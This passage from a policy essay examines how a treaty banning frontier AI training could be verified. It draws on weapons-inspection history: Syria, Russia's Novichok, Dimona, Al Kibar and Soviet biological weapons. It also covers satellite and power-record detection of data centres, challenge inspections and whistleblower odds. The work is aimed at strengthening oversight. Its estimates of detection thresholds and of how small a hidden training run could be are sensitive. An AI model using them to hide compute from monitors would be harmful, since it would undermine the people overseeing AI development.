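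In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions they had seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). The bombs were empty, so they are weak evidence of how much agent Assad kept.

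The work was still under way in late November. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, reported that inspectors had found more suspected production or weapons equipment at the start of the month. Two days later, Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW supervision, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

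British diplomats say the May discovery disproves Assad's claim that he had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The munitions show that Syria's declaration was false, but they are not enough to establish when Syria made them, since a stock hidden in 2013 would look much the same as one built later. The documents may answer that question. Syria told the Security Council in June that it had handed over more than 60,000 pages and arranged 32 visits, the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports. Russia's delegate questioned the find and called for more careful verification.

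Even a government that wants to declare all its chemical weapons may be unable to. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) quotes Syria's envoy, Mohamad Katoub, as saying he does not expect "a 100-percent accurate declaration". Israel bombed some of the remaining weapons sites after Assad fell, and the OPCW had to withdraw its team in March 2026 because the United States and Israel were at war with Iran.

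### Russia's undeclared nerve agents

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that it had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Russia had never declared any Novichoks. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. In 2020 laboratories found a related agent in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The following year 45 members used the treaty's consultation procedure to question Russia about that poisoning, but none requested a challenge inspection. Inspectors could verify the destruction of every declared tonne and still miss the tiny amount needed for an assassination.

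In both countries, inspectors could account for the weapons the government had declared but could not show that it had declared everything. An AI treaty would face the same problem with data centres.

### Inspecting a suspected data centre within a day

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which produced Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, proposes challenge inspections on a 24-hour timetable. Intelligence or an insider's report would prompt the request, and inspectors would look for prohibited training or unregistered chips.

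With 1,000 H100s, breaking the proposed ban would take about 12 days. The five-day delay that the chemical treaty allows would use up more than 40% of that time, while a one-day delay would use up less than 9%. But with 10,000 H100s the run would take about 28 hours, so even with a one-day delay, inspectors might arrive just as it ended.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes building limits on computation into chips and using inspections and audits to check compliance afterwards. Enforcement would then depend less on inspectors arriving in time. The paper acknowledges that many of the hardware controls are not ready.

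Inspectors who got inside could count the chips and examine the power supply and cooling. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a data centre inspection could probably detect an unauthorised training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity. A short-notice visit is therefore better suited to enforcing the draft treaty's rule on hardware, which anyone holding 1,000 unregistered H100s has broken regardless of what the chips were computing.

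The chemical treaty's version of managed access would also fail for AI inspections. It allows a government to log off its computers and cover its electronic equipment, because a chemical inspector does not need them. An AI inspector would be looking for evidence on those computers. The closest substitute is the secure computer described earlier, but its recording devices must be installed before the run.

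Armed forces would object most to inspections. They keep classified data on their computers, and a treaty that let inspectors read it would stand little chance of ratification. Exempting military sites altogether would leave the treaty's largest gap where governments are best at keeping secrets. As a compromise, the treaty could cap the number of chips at military sites and let inspectors count them without reading any data. That would limit the scale of any hidden training without ruling it out.

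Rivals could probably agree on how to count chips, since the United States and Russia agreed on how to count nuclear warheads. Under New START, in force from 2011 to February 2026, each country could inspect the other's nuclear bases and related sites 18 times a year, with ten inspections at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only undeployed ones. The host could cover the warheads on a missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

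New START also avoided the problem that has kept challenge inspections from being used. Each side had a yearly quota of 18 visits, so it could inspect a base without accusing anyone. An AI treaty could do the same, but 18 visits would be too few for a country with many data centres. If it had 200 large ones and inspectors chose 18 at random, each would have a 9% chance of a visit that year. By the deterrence formula given earlier, even if every visit uncovered the violation, that would deter an owner only if the loss from exposure were about ten times the gain from success. Inspectors could improve the odds by using intelligence to choose sites, but they could not visit hidden sites under a quota limited to declared ones. The quota also did not keep inspections going when relations were bad. The two sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia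 suspended its participation in 2023.

When the suspect is a small group, the inspection request goes to a government that may know nothing about the group and have every reason to help. Its police could search the building under a warrant, perhaps before foreign inspectors could arrive. International inspection becomes essential when the government is protecting the group or other countries suspect that it is.

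### Proving a negative

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, not seismology. The negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required intrusive inspection.

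Daley expects the same dispute over AI, and expects it to be self-reinforcing. Closer monitoring gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Restricting what inspectors see to protect those secrets leaves doubt, which opponents of a treaty can use to demand still closer monitoring. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence help inspectors detect violations, but also help them infer things they were never supposed to learn.

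Inspections that find nothing never quite remove the suspicion that a country has a hidden site, and how much they reduce it depends on how likely each visit is to find a site that exists. Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 50% chance of a hidden site. If each visit has a 20% chance of finding it, the chance that it exists falls to about 10% after ten visits that find nothing, and to about 1% after 20. But if each visit has only a 2% chance of finding it, 20 such visits reduce the figure to just 40%. Inspectors rarely know how likely their visits are to succeed. In Syria, they could not know how much they had missed until the government fell.

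Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that a treaty does not need proof of compliance. He considered verification good enough if it detects any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Wasil, Reed and colleagues take a similar view of AI. They accept that each of their ten methods can fail, and propose using several together so that one can detect what another misses. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of detecting a hidden data centre, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. But the methods may not be independent, since a site hidden well enough to defeat one may defeat the others too.

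Daley responds by considering a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them, without any limit on capability. Each side would get warning, and could tolerate a small error because both would still be developing AI. He admits that a country expecting a decisive lead would have no reason to give its rival that warning.

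Nitze's standard is much harder to meet under a ban on superintelligence. Seventy hidden bombs are a serious breach of the chemical treaty, but they do not undo the destruction of 1,300 tons. The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that a single project that reaches superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. On that view, any successful run is a significant violation, and inspectors would have to find every one in time. People who think one illicit model would be dangerous but containable can accept a treaty with gaps like those inspectors left in Syria.

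## Satellites, physical traces and intelligence

Even if a government turns inspectors away, other countries' intelligence services can photograph its territory from orbit, intercept its communications and test the air downwind. They can also target sites it never declared. In four well-known cases of secret nuclear plants, outsiders identified the plant before it began operating. The decisive clue seldom came from satellite photographs, though, and identification usually took at least two years from the start of construction.

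### Pictures, intercepts and traces

Photographs show roads, fences, power lines and the outlines of buildings, but they reveal little about what the buildings are for, because a roof over a reactor can look much like a roof over a warehouse. Intercepted communications can reveal purpose if the listeners already know whom to monitor. After the Ghouta attack in 2013, the United States announced that it had intercepted communications in which a senior Syrian official confirmed that the government had used chemical weapons.

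Physical traces are the hardest evidence to explain away. In September 1949 an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive dust, and from it scientists worked out that the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb a few days earlier. Other stages of a weapons programme leave much less to find. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large buildings or produces detectable emissions, whereas a team can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. Intelligence services therefore concentrate on the plants that make the bomb material. These are the four cases:

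| Site | Work began | Outsiders identified it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | About 1958 | 1960 | An Israeli oil executive told an American businessman |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | An exile group announced it; US intelligence may already have known |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | By 2009 | Several intelligence sources, never fully disclosed |
| Al Kibar, Syria | About 2001 | 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building |

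Natanz and Fordow are Iranian uranium enrichment plants, which the United States and Israel have since bombed. An Iranian opposition group revealed Natanz at a press conference in Washington in August 2002, and private analysts then identified it in commercial satellite images. When inspectors took swipe samples there the next year, they found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand equipment from abroad, and the IAEA later found that the evidence mostly supported this explanation.

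Fordow lies inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that it was an enrichment plant. American officials said their intelligence services had been watching the site for several years and believed Iran had disclosed it because it knew the site had been discovered. The year in the table is therefore the latest possible date, and the services may have understood what the site was well before then.

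### Dimona

According to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015), Israel began its secret nuclear effort in 1955, signed a deal with France in 1957 and started digging in the Negev desert within about a year. The United States was then helping Israel build a small research reactor elsewhere, and that open project served as cover for the secret one.

The first known report of a reactor near Dimona reached the American embassy in Tel Aviv in the summer of 1960. An American businessman had heard about it from an Israeli oil executive and told diplomats that it would generate electricity. That September the ambassador, Ogden Reid, flew near the site in a helicopter and asked what the construction was. His host, Addy Cohen, a Treasury official, said it was a textile plant. In November Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineering professor at the University of Michigan,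 visited Israel as a guest of its atomic energy commission and learned that the project involved plutonium. Military attachés photographed the reactor dome. On 8 December American intelligence concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

By then the project had been under construction for at least two years, and suppliers in two countries knew about it. Cohen and Burr argue that discovery a year or two earlier might have ended it, because Washington could have pressed France and Norway, which had agreed to sell Israel heavy water for the reactor. That is plausible, but the American response in 1960 gives some reason to doubt it. Although Eisenhower's government was privately angry, it was cautious in public. It asked Israel for explanations and encouraged it to accept visits by American scientists, but with only weeks left in office it did little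 more.

Finding the building also did not settle what Israel was doing in it. A separate American report from December 1960 stated flatly that Dimona would include a plutonium extraction plant and that the project was for weapons. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, found no later American report that treated the question as settled until the late 1960s. A September 1961 estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, listed Israel as "possibly" having decided to build a bomb. Three years later analysts wrongly concluded that Israel had "not yet decided", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's* (2012). In February 1967 Israeli sources told the embassy that the extraction plant was finished or nearly so, which would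 put Israel six to eight weeks from a bomb. The State Department's analysts could neither confirm nor disprove the sources' claim.

Other intelligence services did worse. In 1985, West Germany's was still telling ministers that it had no proof of Israeli nuclear weapons, as the political scientist Alex Bollfrass reports in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

### Al Kibar

In April 2008, the CIA told Congress and the press how it had followed the Syrian case. In 2005 it had received indications that Syrians and North Koreans were working on something in eastern Syria. It ordered satellite images of the whole region, and analysts noticed a large, isolated building, already complete on the outside, in a valley near the Euphrates. They could not tell what it was for, because they saw none of the heavy power lines, ventilation or cooling equipment they expected at a reactor.

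In the spring of 2007, Israel shared with Washington photographs it had obtained from inside the building. They showed a reactor under construction that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon, which North Korea had used to make its plutonium. The CIA had high confidence that the building housed a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because it could not find a plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush decided against an air strike and proposed diplomacy. Israel bombed the building on the night of 5 September 2007, shortly before the reactor could have started operating.

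In an opinion article, the Jewish Policy Center describes the Bush administration as blindsided by the Israeli intelligence. That is a little harsh, since the Americans had already found the building and had looked at it for about two years without being able to identify it.

Syria cleared away the ruins of the building bombed in 2007 and put up another in its place. IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor. In 2025 it reported more uranium particles in samples taken at a related site in 2024, 17 years after the bombing.

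### How often the estimates are right

Bollfrass used archives to compare what American, British and German intelligence services wrote about other countries' nuclear programmes during the Cold War with what historians now know. He reports in Good Authority that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, while continental European services got about half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

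He found that estimates were better where the IAEA applied stricter inspections. Even inspectors who check only declared sites make secret work harder to hide. Estimates were worse for large, complex programmes and, more surprisingly, for those that relied on imports. American and British intelligence watched A.Q. Khan from early in his career as a buyer and still underestimated Pakistan's programme.

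Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's "Misestimation" (2014) found nearly the opposite, that American intelligence usually overestimated individual countries' nuclear programmes. A conference paper with the same subtitle, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes the method. It covered 16 of the 25 states believed to have tried to build a bomb and classed the American estimate of each programme as too high, too low or correct. Overestimates were the most common, and the paper attributed them mainly to the influence of existing policy on analysts. Koch's *Weapons grade* (2010), an account of Montgomery's research, reports nine overestimates in 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

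Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. Bollfrass scored individual estimates, while Montgomery and Mount gave each country a single verdict. Suppose a service writes 100 estimates about a country and exaggerates in five of them. Its success rate is 95% by Bollfrass's method, but if those five were the ones that mattered, a historian could fairly record the country as a case of overestimation.

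The studies also measured different things. According to Schneider's *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2020), Bollfrass included judgements about what a country had already done or was doing. An intelligence service that tracks current work will tend to miss whatever the country has hidden, and so underestimate its progress. Forecasts are more likely to overestimate it, because most countries that could build a bomb never did. Montgomery and Mount also selected states believed to have wanted a bomb, several of which, like Libya, made little progress.

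Schneider's results support this explanation. He examined 12 declassified American assessments of worldwide trends in nuclear proliferation, written between 1957 and 1991, and compared the number of states each one expected to seek or acquire nuclear weapons with the number that did. He ignored statements that a country "might" or "could" do so, because nothing could prove them wrong. Eight assessments were far too high, three were slightly too low and one was about right overall. He attributes this pattern to analysts who had little evidence of a government's intentions and inferred them from its technical ability.

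In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), Miller scored 199 American judgements of countries' intentions from 1957 to 1966. A judgement counted as correct if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened within the stated period, or gave it less than even odds and it did not. Nearly 80% were correct overall, but the rate rose from about half in 1957 and 1958 to about 86% from 1960 onwards. America's first spy satellites, called Corona, entered service in between. Miller explains in the online appendix that they are unlikely to have caused the improvement, because most of it concerned allies in Europe, which Corona was not photographing for this purpose. Corona did target Israel, but judgements about Israel became less accurate.

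An intelligence service can also have a high success rate without finding any secret sites. If five countries out of 100 have a hidden programme, a service that reports "no programme" for all 100 will be right 95% of the time but miss all five. Bollfrass's figure is good evidence that American and British analysts were competent, but it does not measure their chance of detecting any particular holdout, which is the probability used in the deterrence formula.

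### A data centre from above

AI data centres look better suited to satellite monitoring than nuclear plants, because they use so much electricity and have to get rid of the heat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from 2026, lists what an analyst can recognise in images sharp enough to show objects 50 centimetres across. These include very large halls with pale, flat roofs, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling towers topped with big circular fans. Images taken during construction can also show the floor layout, from which an analyst may be able to estimate how many racks of computers will fit.

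One of its two case studies is a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the builder announced that the steel structure was complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something different by "steel structure", but the images were a more accurate guide to progress than the press release.

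The other case is Colossus, the Memphis site where Elon Musk's company xAI trains its models. By April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane for local campaigners showed 35 gas turbines there, though xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an October satellite image showed 12. A satellite image could also have revealed the original 35.

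Measuring a site's computing power is much less precise. For its Frontier Data Centers Hub, released in November 2025, Epoch AI counts the cooling units in an image, uses industry standards to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimates how much power the site can use. For Colossus this gives a range of 200 to 500 MW, from a third below the published figure of 300 MW to two-thirds above it. An image does not show how fast the fans are turning, and some Amazon data centres have no obvious cooling equipment to count.

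That range in power translates into a large range in the number of chips, which a treaty would regulate. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each. At that rate, 200 to 500 MW could supply about 170,000 to 420,000 H100s. Someone could hide a great many chips within an error of that size, even at a known site.

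Both projects also studied sites whose locations were already public. The Federation of American Scientists says ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding an unknown data centre, since even a huge one can look like any other industrial building. Cost is another obstacle for private groups. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so photographing the whole United States once would cost around $150 million. Governments have their own satellites, but people or reliable software would still have to identify a data centre among millions of buildings. Automated detection is still mostly conceptual, according to the study.

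Heat sensors may help find hidden computers, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. It could show that a supposedly empty warehouse was hot, but it would have more trouble showing whether the heat came from computers, a bakery or a foundry.

### Where a site stops standing out

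No study gives a definite size below which a data centre cannot be distinguished from ordinary industry. The 2026 study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may sit inside existing buildings and lack the features analysts look for. The limit for satellites alone is therefore probably around 50 MW, enough to power about 42,000 H100s.

Electricity records should make smaller data centres detectable. A power company knows its large customers, and in Memphis the local utility had published the location and capacity of two of the substations at Colossus. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, few enough for a government to investigate one by one. Below 10 MW, it would face many more data centres, plus factories and hospitals with similar demand. So 10 MW, or about 8,300 H100s, is a reasonable guess for where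 power use stops being a useful clue.

Both limits are far above the size of site that a ban would have to catch. A site with 8,300 H100s could break the draft treaty's ban in about a day and a half, and a cluster of 1,000 draws only about 1.2 MW. The 10,000-chip site that Scher and colleagues expected intelligence services to find would draw 12 MW, just above the lower limit. The services would probably need electricity records or a tip to find it, because the 2026 study suggests that a satellite search alone would probably fail.

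The limits will also get worse as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing that needs 50 MW now would need about 12 MW in three years.

### Why some researchers would track chips instead

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into searching for hidden buildings. They doubt that a search would reliably find a state's hidden data centres. Developers are learning to train one model across several distant data centres, so a state could split 100,000 chips among twenty less conspicuous sites. Each site would hold 5,000 chips and draw 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes.

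Their second reason is that a search for data centres would mostly find ones that are not used for AI. In 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to other work. Inspectors would spend their time on banks and web hosts, and governments would have to open buildings that run classified networks, just to confirm that there were no AI chips inside. Their third reason is that the supply chain is narrow, with fewer than 20 factories to monitor.

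Searching buildings may be the only way left to find chips that buyers already hold without a record. Bollfrass found that intelligence was worse on programmes that imported heavily, although one might expect purchases abroad to expose them. A system for tracking chips would therefore need better sales records than the intelligence services had. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data centre construction as well, and think that may be enough where a government is only regulating companies on its own territory.

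### Two years to find a plant, four months to build a data centre

Outsiders needed about two years to identify Dimona and Natanz, possibly a little longer for Fordow, and about six for Al Kibar. These delays were tolerable because the builders were also slow. Dimona's reactor did not start until the early 1960s, and Natanz had no large enrichment plant running until 2007.

AI projects leave less time for detection. A large data centre normally takes 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, about as long as it took to find Dimona. But xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in an existing factory building in 122 days. A much smaller group might need the same four months to fit out a building, then 12 days of running 1,000 H100s to break the draft treaty's ban.

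Suppose intelligence services have an even chance of finding a hidden data centre within two years, and that their chance of finding it is the same in each month it stays hidden. Their chance of finding it within those four and a half months is then about 12%. A group that understood those odds would hold back only if it stood to lose more than seven times as much as it hoped to gain. The two-year figure is optimistic, because it comes from sites that somebody did find. But a private group might be exposed sooner than a state that builds a nuclear plant in a desert and can keep neighbours and journalists away. The group has to deal with a landlord, a power company and its own employees, any of whom might talk long before an analyst noticed the site in satellite images.

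## Insiders who report

People who work on a secret project know what goes on inside the building, while satellite analysts have to guess. Between 1986 and 1995, insiders from Israel, the Soviet Union and Iraq disclosed weapons work that inspectors and satellites had missed. All three took great personal risks, but their disclosures had very different results.

### Vanunu, Pasechnik and Kamel

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona until 1985 and secretly photographed its underground plant for extracting plutonium. American scientists had visited Dimona in the 1960s, but their hosts never showed them that plant. In October 1986 the Sunday Times published Vanunu's account and estimated that Israel had up to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had assumed. By then Vanunu was a prisoner. An Israeli agent had persuaded him to fly from London to Rome, where her colleagues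 drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel kept its weapons and its policy of neither confirming nor denying them, and its allies took no serious action.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed an institute in Biopreparat, a Soviet research network presented as civilian. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had signed, has no inspectors. On a visit to Paris in 1989, Pasechnik walked into the British embassy and asked for asylum (Zilinskas 2006, *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*). Soviet law treated defection as treason, punishable by death. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a biological weapons effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

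Soviet leaders went on denying the programme. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that the American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990 and that Mikhail Gorbachev received a memo on the subject the next day. In August his foreign minister still told the Americans, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts first visited the laboratories in January 1991, about 15 months after Pasechnik defected, and left more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

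Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programmes before he fled to Jordan in August 1995. Inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit producing biological agents. Within weeks of his flight Iraq, apparently afraid of what he would say, also admitted putting those agents into bombs and missile warheads. It disclosed a crash effort to make a nuclear weapon from reactor fuel, and handed over more than half a million pages of documents that it said Kamel had hidden on a farm. Kamel went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days.

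Kamel's disclosure had the fastest results, probably because Iraq was under sanctions and inspectors were already in the country with the right to follow up on what they learned. In 2002, American officials cited his defection as evidence of hidden weapons but omitted his statement to the UN that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the Gulf War, which turned out to be largely true. They also relied on another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing his story about mobile germ laboratories. An informant's report is therefore a good reason to inspect a site but weak grounds for attacking it.

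### How likely is someone to talk?

Suppose n people know about a secret project, and each has a chance q of reporting it in any one year. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one reports is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each member has a 1% chance of exposing a secret each year, a group of 50 has about a 39% chance of exposure each year, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to be exposed. The 1% is only illustrative. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated the rate from three real secrets: a surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA), unsound forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated.

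For each secret, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years before it came out. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then, and calculated the yearly rate of leaks per person. The NSA programme stayed secret for six years at an agency with 30,000 staff, which implies about four leaks a year per million people. The FBI secret also lasted about six years, but among 500 staff, which implies 245 leaks a year per million.

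| Chance that each person reports in a year | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (illustration) | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (NSA) | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Grimes wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed, and he chose low exposure rates to make the test harder. For small groups, those rates imply that secrets are easy to keep. At the NSA rate, a secret shared by 50 people would have about a 1% chance of exposure in 50 years.

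However, the estimates are very shaky. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which would make his rates too high. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole agencies when far fewer people could have known, which would make the rates too low. For example, if only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known, Grimes's method would give a rate of 0.44% per person per year, and a group of 50 would have a 20% chance of exposure each year instead of 1.2%.

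In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), readers also criticized Grimes's mathematics. One problem is that his formula uses the probability of a leak where it needs the expected number of leaks, so it never gives a conspiracy more than a 63% chance of exposure in its first year, however many people are in it. For a group of 50, this error hardly matters. The uncertainty about q matters far more, since it moves the estimate from almost zero to one in five.

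Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three people who exposed these secrets was a conspirator. The FBI's Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, revealed fraud he had taken no part in. This suggests that the most likely informant is a colleague who works near a secret project but doesn't belong to it. A large company hiding a forbidden training run would have many such colleagues, while a small group whose members had all joined for that purpose would have few.

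### Loyalty, shared belief and compartments

The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but members of a group influence one another and often joined for the same reasons. Suppose half of all secret groups are so united that nobody would ever report, while in the other half each member has a 2% chance of reporting each year. The average is still 1%, but a group of 1,000 has only a 50% chance of exposure in a year, instead of near certainty, and adding members or waiting longer would not raise it. Authorities who used the average would be far too confident of detecting the groups that worried them most.

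A ban would probably make the people who defied it more united. Scher (2026) guesses in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Those who carried on despite the threat of prison would include the most committed, who are the least likely to inform on each other.

Compartments instead reduce the number of people who have anything to report. Zilinskas writes that most scientists and technicians in the Soviet programme didn't know its purpose, because officials gave each secret activity a peaceful or defensive cover story. Biopreparat employed several thousand of them, according to The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*. If it employed 5,000 and Pasechnik was the first to report in 15 years, that is one report per 75,000 person-years. A rate of 1% a year would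 be 750 times higher.

Cover stories would offer less protection to an AI project under a rule against unregistered hardware, since a technician could report the chips without knowing what they were computing. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) relies partly on this point in arguing that, if a training run were spread over tens of thousands of small sites, nobody could be sure that every technician who visited them would stay silent. This argument is convincing for a network of that size, but much less so for 1,000 chips in one building, which a few people could maintain.

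A developer might also need to keep its secret for only a few months. At an annual rate of 1% per person, a group of 50 has about a 17% chance of exposure in the four and a half months it might take to fit out a building and break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues. Ross (2022) points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that the argument from leaks cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit anyone else.

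### Protection and rewards for informants

*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's argument that people can be expected to expose a conspiracy when they have little to lose and much to gain by doing so. Governments can change both. If they doubled each member's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 2%, the chance of a group of 50 being exposed within a year would rise from 39% to 64%.

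Some AI employees already have legal protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the authorities. This protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so most engineers and data centre technicians must rely on more general whistleblower laws. The European Union's whistleblower protections have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026.

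The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who report AI security flaws or violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley, its sponsor, introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups back the bill, and that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages staff from going to the government.

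Job protection is most useful to someone at a lawful company who wants to stay there. It does little for a member of an illegal project, who would lose the job when the project closed and might face prosecution. To persuade that person to report, governments would have to offer immunity, money or a safe place to live. MIRI says its proposed treaty would give informants incentives and a safe harbour, and Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families.

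The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report breaches of American export controls. They would receive 10% to 30% of the fine collected if it exceeded $1 million, and people who are not American citizens would be eligible, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Act is modelled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that has helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*.

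Supporters of the bill argue that officials now learn of violations too late. Lawfare cites the chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made for China's Huawei. An outside research firm discovered the link by examining a chip, but by then millions had reached China. Officials are also reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew it was breaking the rules. An insider could supply that evidence, and a tip helped expose the Toshiba export scandal in the 1980s.

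The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026, and the bill was pending in the House on 11 June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (whistleblower.law, 2026). In July, *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) listed three other chip bills as likely to go into the Senate's annual defence bill, but did not include this one.

Even if it becomes law, the bounty will apply only to export violations. A group that bought its chips legally in the United States and used them there would owe no fine, so there would be no money to pay an informant. A treaty would need a reward that didn't depend on collecting a fine. $30 million might also not tempt a member who expected a share in the world's first superintelligence. Governments would also have to act on the tips they paid for. The Japanese police had warnings about Aum Shinrikyo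 but failed to act on them in time.

### Asking researchers directly

Authorities could also question people who haven't come forward. Scher proposes that inspectors interview researchers with relevant skills about whether they have done forbidden work since a ban began. The researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

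UN inspectors in Iraq found it hard to get candid answers from people who feared their government. By early March 2003 they had asked 38 Iraqis for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Iraq had no stockpiles left to hide, but many in Washington took this reluctance as a sign of guilt.

AI researchers in open societies would have less to fear, but there are many more of them to interview. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands are relevant to frontier development. Suppose 20 out of 20,000 belonged to a secret project, and interviewers suspected 80% of those 20 and 5% of everyone else. They would then suspect 16 project members and about 1,000 innocent people. Polygraphs might not help much because, as Scher acknowledges, scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even weak signals could justify looking further,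 which makes sense if investigators can compare them with chip purchases or unexplained job changes.

### Who would notice a small AI group?

The best argument for relying on informants is that skilled AI researchers are few, move often between employers and know one another, so colleagues would notice if several disappeared. In a similar case in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project. But he couldn't tell from their silence where they were working. A similar silence would also be harder to notice in AI, because many researchers at private companies already publish little.

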